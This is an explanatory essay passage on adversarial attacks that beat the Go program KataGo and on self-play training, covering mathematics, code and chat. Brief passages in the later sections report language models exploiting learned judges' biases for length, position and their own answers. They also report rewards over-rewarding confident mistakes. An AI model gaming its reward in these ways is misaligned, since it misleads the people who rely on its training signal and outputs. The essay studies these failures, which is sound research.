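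Those win rates depend on how well the exploiting opponent has trained. When the researchers started it against AlphaZero at 1 visit and raised the number in steps to 800, it won around 90% of games. Wang and colleagues read the graph of this experiment as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. KataGo at ten million visits is clearly superhuman. But the AlphaZero experiment was done by a different team on a different program, so the weakness is less likely to be an accident of KataGo's training.

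### Training on the attack

If KataGo misplays rings because self-play rarely produces them, adding rings to its training games should help. In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more examples. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move.

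The May 2023 network's success ended when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary, meaning they continued its training against that network. The adversary learned a slightly different cyclic attack and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this with KataGo's December 2023 network and found two successful attacks. The first is the gift attack, which involves no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rules forbid that because it would recreate an earlier whole-board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The blunder is odd because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

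The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman. The adversary used 6% as much training computation as KataGo. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as hard for people to learn. The second attack, another cyclic one, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

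In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This fine-tuning took about 290 GPU-days, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train the KataGo network it was attacking.

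### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few attack positions to preserve its strength in normal games. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up more strength for a better defence. They started with the KataGo network from 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved defender.

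Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against its training adversary, though it rarely reached 100%. It also beat the earlier adversaries, and each adversary generally beat the earlier defenders. Both sides were evidently improving rather than rotating through the same few strategies.

Even so, the ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played any of the earlier defenders. With less than 5% of the final defender's training computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. This adversary first leads the defender to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap of two points between them, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. Bamboo joints are often efficient, but here they become part of a long ring. In the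 example Tseng and colleagues analyse, the defender fills its own last liberty when it could have captured stones instead.

The defence held up much better against this new adversary with more search, and the adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But the defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final defender lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo. Some of that deficit could come from how the researchers ran the training, and a larger network might learn the defence without forgetting as much. Tseng and colleagues found that most of the procedure's computation went into finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

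### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on larger groups. If a group forms a ring, a rule that passes liberty counts from stone to stone could count the same liberties more than once.

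Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly combine information from any parts of the board. The program learned only from self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine could also repeat the attack by hand. The weakness therefore does not depend on a convolutional network, although a much larger transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues cite another group's network that combines convolutions with a transformer and was less vulnerable to a set of cyclic positions, but not immune.

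The transformer result is poor evidence about how much compute it takes to exploit such a program. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and the adversary that beat it had 2,632, including its original training against KataGo.

### Is self-play to blame?

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. Both sides have the same strength and evaluate positions the same way, so if they rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it. The program could then learn a way of evaluating groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

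This is a conjecture. All the programs in these experiments learned through self-play with deep networks, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. Tseng and colleagues also mention deep learning in general as a possible cause. A better test would be to train a Go program against a varied population of opponents, with a similar network and the same amount of computation, and then train an adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues propose population methods as a possible defence but did not try them.

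Self-play's narrow range of positions can explain why KataGo had no defence against rings in 2022, but it less easily explains why a program that has since practised on many rings still loses to slightly different ones. The attacks vary in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. An amateur learns one idea and applies it to all of them, while the networks seem to learn something closer to a collection of cases.

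In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article about the defence experiments, the writer gwern suggested that the newer attacks may exploit the limits of search. In gwern's account, the collapse comes so many moves later that the network does not detect the danger, and the search gives the relevant moves too few visits to find it. KataGo's developer replied that the attacks on the final defender and the transformer were both still cyclic attacks, and he thought it mattered little which variant an adversary happened to find. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that misjudges rings would also direct the search away from the moves that capture them.

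### Large holes or rare mistakes

These results may mean that self-play leaves large gaps in a program's knowledge that more self-play does not close. The adversary that beat KataGo's 2022 network also beat one with about a quarter as much training, so roughly quadrupling the training had not fixed the problem. KataGo improved at defending rings only after its developers added ring positions from adversaries and people to the training games. Years of ordinary self-play had not supplied enough of these positions.

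The other interpretation is that these weaknesses are rare, shrink with search and training, and matter little for ordinary strength. Adversaries do win less often when KataGo searches more. The last column of this table gives estimates of how much search KataGo would need for an even match, found by converting each pair of win rates to Elo and assuming that every tenfold increase in visits shifts the rating gap by the same amount.

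| KataGo network | Adversary's share of KataGo's training computation | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Visits needed for an even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million | about 160 million |
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | about 12,000 |
| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | about 140,000 |
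| After nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | about 18,000 |

The estimates are crude, especially the first, which extends the trend far beyond any game played. Ten million visits take KataGo an hour or more, so 160 million would take at least 16 hours per move, to break even with a player that loses to amateurs. Training on attack positions cut the number of visits needed by a factor of a thousand or more, which strongly supports the second reading. But the number rose between May 2023 and May 2024, even though KataGo was still training on attack positions, because the researchers found better adversaries.

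Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much computation to be practical. Fine-tuning their attack against the defended network took more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack. Tseng and colleagues likewise suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, because learning to resist any one fixed attack takes little computation, but nobody knows how large the collection would have to be.

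It is also unclear how vulnerable KataGo is today. Tseng and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in April 2025 and still concluded that no defence they tested withstood an adversary trained against it. There appears to be no published attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024. KataGo's networks have since had about two more years of training, so the ring weakness may have shrunk. The match against Shin Jin-seo is little evidence either way, because he won by playing ordinary Go.

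For someone who wants a strong opponent or reliable analysis of normal games, the second reading is mostly right, since players used KataGo for years without running into the problem. But the optimistic answer about self-play is about improving all the way to perfect play, and a perfect player has zero exploitability. KataGo's exploitability in 2022 was still close to the maximum, despite its superhuman rating. It has probably fallen since, but most of the known progress came from training on attacks that someone else had to find first.

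## Self-play where the winner is harder to define

If Go's clear win condition explains the success of self-play, self-play should work less well on tasks where the winner is harder to determine. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves and found roughly this pattern. Improvement was strongest when feedback came from a proof checker, weaker when it came from running and testing a program, weaker still when it came from a trained model acting as judge, and weakest when it came from a model's confidence in its own answers.

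Chen, Wang and Qu call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Tasks with exact checkers also tend to have other advantages, such as a large supply of problems, so we can't conclude that the checkers explain the ranking. The individual systems are more informative because we can see what each lacks besides a win condition.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a computer language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. This check is as exact and automatic as Tromp–Taylor scoring and requires no mathematical skill.

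*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position is a list of what the program may assume and what it still has to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list, for example by splitting one goal into two. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search uses both.

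Each tactic subtracts one point, so short proofs score best. When a goal splits into parts that must all be proved, only the part with the longest proof counts. Parts that take 3 and 10 tactics lose 10 points, while parts that take 6 and 7 lose only 7, although both proofs use 13 tactics in total. Training therefore favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play produces all the later positions. Mathematics has no such starting point, so someone has to supply the problems. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal problems in Lean. Mistranslated problems were still useful because each was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. But a mistranslation matters when someone wants the answer to the original question,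 since Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

AlphaProof also has no opponent. A theorem stays equally hard as the program improves, whereas a Go program's opponent gets stronger along with it. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates simpler or more general variants of the target and trains on those first. The variants partly replace an opponent of matching strength, because the program can solve a few of them and learn from the proofs.

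AlphaProof also learned from human work first, so in this respect it is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. Its network trained on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words or symbols) of code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. The main self-improvement phase that followed took about 80,000 chip-days.

Hubert and colleagues tested the finished program on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

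| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

They conclude that training on variants solves problems that more search alone would not. The table is weak evidence for this, because 50 chip-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 chip-hours. Search with the same budget might have closed some of the gap.

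At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two programs scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Lean checks proofs in all three subjects equally well, so the win condition cannot explain the difference. The training problems or Lean's library of known results may have suited combinatorics less well, though Hubert and colleagues did not test this.

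Later systems have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, which each solved all 12. Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These systems use different methods, with Aristotle combining tree search with informal reasoning, while Seed-Prover's developers trained it to use software tools. But they all use Lean, which suggests that the exact checker matters more than any particular way of learning from it.

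Such a program might also supply its own problems, so that nobody would need to add any after the start. Schaul imagines a closed system that works towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The program earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement on a fixed list, and it can invent intermediate theorems to help itself.

A program rewarded for setting problems may learn to set useless ones. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Self-Guided Self-Play, whose developers ran into this difficulty and added a third role, a guide that scores each problem for relevance. A proof checker cannot do the guide's job, because it would also accept a correct proof of a pointless theorem.

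### Programs that run

Computer code has a less clear win condition than Go. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected one, but a program that passes every test may still be wrong.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on coding problems that the models set for themselves. The same model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output. As solver, it gets two of these three items and has to work out the third. For example, given a program that computes x² + 1 and the input 3, it has to find the output, 10.

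- If the output is missing, the only right answer is 10.
- If the input is missing, −3 is as good as 3, and Python can confirm this by running the program.
- If the program is missing, 3x + 1 fits the example too. More examples would rule it out, but no finite list of examples rules out every wrong program.

The proposer takes the place of Go's evenly matched opponent. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that it gets nothing when s is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. By the measure of information used earlier for Go games, an attempt gives 1 bit when the solver has an even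 chance of success, but only about 0.54 bits when the chance is one in eight.

Self-taught coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests. Although the training contained only code, the 7-billion-weight model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with 0.65 for similar models trained on human-written coding problems. Averaged over both subjects, the self-taught models also beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human examples, but by only 1.8 points.

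The "zero" in the title refers to the training problems. The models had learned from large amounts of human writing and code before self-play began, so the experiment cannot show how far a language model would get if it started from random, like AlphaGo Zero.

### When the model marks its own answers

R-Zero, another system from 2025, also has one model, the Challenger, set problems for another, the Solver. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, both start as copies of the same language model, and the Challenger looks for problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, rather than getting the correct answer from a Python interpreter.

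A majority vote can be useful if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If 9 of 16 attempts give the answer 10 and the other seven all differ, training toward the majority makes 10 more likely. But if the most common answer is wrong, training makes that error even more common in the next vote.

Pu and colleagues tested how much this matters in a system similar to Absolute Zero, using a model with 4 billion weights. The solver had to predict a program's output. They rewarded it either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own 15 other attempts. They also tested the system with and without a strict filter on the training data, which they call a gate. The gate admitted only programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice. Without it, almost anything the proposer wrote could enter.

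They ran the experiment in Python and in a tiny language of 15 operations where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training, with a range where two runs differed only in the proposer's reward.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | Yes | 67% | 60–63% |
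| True output | No | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | No | under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter, a solver that never saw a correct answer did almost as well as one that did. The Python training runs failed without it, even when the solver was given true outputs. The proposer had filled the training data with problems that had no single right answer to learn, because the programs' output varied between executions. Some programs, for instance, printed a collection in no fixed order.

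Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training problems matters more for stability than the reward. However, their filter works by running every program, so the successful agreement runs still relied on an exact automatic check, applied to the questions instead of the answers. In the tiny language, where every question has one answer, rewards based on true outputs kept the solver near its starting level even without a filter, while rewards based on agreement made it much worse. Go is like the tiny language in this respect, since legal play always leads to a position that the rules can score. The experiment therefore supports the premise about feedback more than Pu and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

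The filter could admit some bad problems without much harm. When the researchers let in 20% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy on new problems was 65.1%, compared with 67.4% under the strict filter. At 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%. Pu and colleagues explain that their model also learns what problems to set, so bad problems in the data lead to more bad problems. Rad and colleagues' equation for noisy checkers predicts that learning would slow at a 40% error rate rather than collapse. The comparison is loose, because they studied errors in marking answers and the errors here were in admitting problems.

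In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let in 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, a run that admitted the same 5% from the start ended at 66.8%. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

Even the strict runs eventually stopped improving. With the correct output as the reward, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly until step 440, mostly from old problems, and then stagnated. In the strict run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's late attempts qualified as training problems. The proposer could no longer produce enough new problems of suitable difficulty. Such a shortage is less likely in Go, because each improvement in the player also produces a stronger opponent.

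Training can also collapse when the reward is correct and the model doesn't choose its own problems. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study of language models that learned to program from a pass-or-fail signal. The models' first-try success rate rose and then fell within the same run, sometimes to almost zero, and standard penalties for changing the model too much did not prevent the decline.

### Tasks without a right answer

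Most conversation has no correct answer to compare a model's output with. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN, a method in which a model instead competes against its previous version. The old version answers questions for which the researchers already have human reference answers. The new version learns to tell the human answers from the old version's, which makes it more likely to write the human kind. It then becomes the old version for the next round.

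Suppose the human reference answers to a question are A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, while the model writes A in 40% and B in 60%. An A is then more likely to be human, so training makes the model write A more often. Once it writes A in 70% of cases, no one can tell its answers from the human ones better than by chance, and training stops changing the model. Chen and colleagues prove that their method has only one optimum, where the model's answers match the human data in this way.

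Now suppose the model discovers an answer C that is better than both but never appears in the reference data. C is immediately recognizable as machine-written, so training makes it rarer. This rule would have discouraged AlphaGo from playing move 37, which looked so unlike human play. SPIN has an improving opponent and a definite win condition, but that condition rewards resemblance to human answers, so we cannot expect the method to go far beyond them.

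SPIN worked well within that limit. Using 50,000 questions from a dataset the model had already trained on, it raised the average score on one set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.94 to 6.78. Further training by ordinary imitation of the same dataset brought no more gain and sometimes lowered the scores.

To go beyond imitation, developers can have a second language model judge the answers. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, such judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour long answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Training can exploit these biases, as it did with the Go judge who liked large captures. The survey cites research in which a model's answers improved at first, then got worse as it kept training against a learned judge.

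When a model judges its own answers, the same network produces both the mistakes and the judgements. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study in which rewards tied to the model's confidence systematically over-rewarded its confident mistakes. In another study, models from three companies revised their own answers ten times without outside help. The amount of content they changed fell by 55% over the ten rounds, and the revisions amounted to rewording. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make the models change more of the content again.

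The difficulty is older than language models. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

SPIRAL, a project from 2025, trains language models by having them play games against themselves, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. SPIRAL reports that the models also became better at mathematics. The rules determine who wins each game, but winning at poker is only a proxy for reasoning well. The games are also small. Once two players have mastered tic-tac-toe, they draw every time and learn nothing from further games.

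### One try or a hundred

The sceptics' argument about Go has a close parallel in language models trained with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. If the model has to produce a good answer before training can reward it, training may only bring out abilities the model already had.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

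1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first on 20% of its tries and the second on 2% before training. After training, it solves the first on 90% of tries and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, so it looks about four times as good. But its pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%, because in 100 tries the untrained model would almost certainly have solved the first problem and probably the second.

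In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but with many tries they did not solve a wider set of problems than the original models. In *ProRL*, however, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that after longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original failed on every try.

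These results are compatible, since the second model had trained for longer and on other tasks. A high pass@k may also partly reflect luck. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting it within 1,000 tries. Pass@k can also miss a rare ability. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each try would fail all 1,000 about 37% of the time, so an ability that looks new may have been present earlier but too rare to notice.

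This last possibility matters less than it seems. In Go, a player who chooses at random among 250 legal moves on each of 75 turns has one chance in about 10^180 of playing any particular sequence, including a superhuman one. Given unlimited tries, a random player would therefore eventually play every sequence AlphaGo Zero learned to play. Yet nobody would say that training merely brought out an ability the random player already had. An ability that appears once in 10^180 tries is absent for practical purposes, so the argument about language models is really about how rare a success can be before training can no longer find and strengthen it.

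AlphaProof provides some evidence that training can add abilities. Late in training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps. According to Hubert and colleagues, earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. Lean checks every step of a proof, so lucky guesses at the final answer cannot explain the result. But the search follows the network's suggestions and may keep returning to the same bad ideas, so extra search steps are not independent tries.

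In July 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu still treated the question as open and described research on when training brings out existing abilities and where that account fails. The results from ProRL and AlphaProof make it hard to defend the claim that reinforcement learning never adds anything. It is much less certain whether longer training keeps adding abilities, and both systems started with a lot of human knowledge.

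### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are optimistic about progress on tasks beyond games. They argue that human data will not take AI much further in fields such as mathematics and science because it contains only what people already know, and that programs should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

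Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from measurable consequences, such as a heart rate, an exam result or the carbon dioxide level in the air. A person who judges a plan before anyone has tried it tends to reject good ideas that look strange. Measuring the plan's results avoids this. Go's scoring rule had the same advantage over the commentators when AlphaGo played move 37.

An obvious reply is that most goals have no win condition. Heart rate, for example, is easy to measure but is not the same as health. A program rewarded for lowering it could simply recommend a drug that slows the heart. Schaul makes the related point that reliable measures for language mostly cover narrow tasks.

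Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and the system could learn from the user's reactions which measurements to reward and by how much. People could then correct a bad reward, but a person would again be the final judge, and people are slow, can be wrong, and may not notice the harm from a bad reward until much later.

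Real consequences are also slow to appear. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days, but a program that teaches schoolchildren may have to wait a year for exam results. It would also lack a perfect simulator like Go's, so it could not rerun the year with a different lesson plan.

Schaul proposes replacing one universal measure with many narrow games, each with its own reliable score. A person or another program would still have to choose the games, but could let the program being trained play one for a while and then check whether the game had helped. This is easier than scoring every answer correctly, though it still requires a way to recognise what counts as help.

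Scientific research has the same gap. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a test in which twelve leading language models assessed 1,099 research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had already rated. The models were consistently too optimistic. Even a reliable assessor could only rate the proposals it received, and would not detect that a different question had become more worthwhile. Hubert and colleagues see a similar limit in mathematics, where competition problems use a fixed set of concepts but researchers have to invent new ones. Lean can verify a theorem about a new concept, but they write that it is an open question how to give a program a sense of which concepts are interesting.
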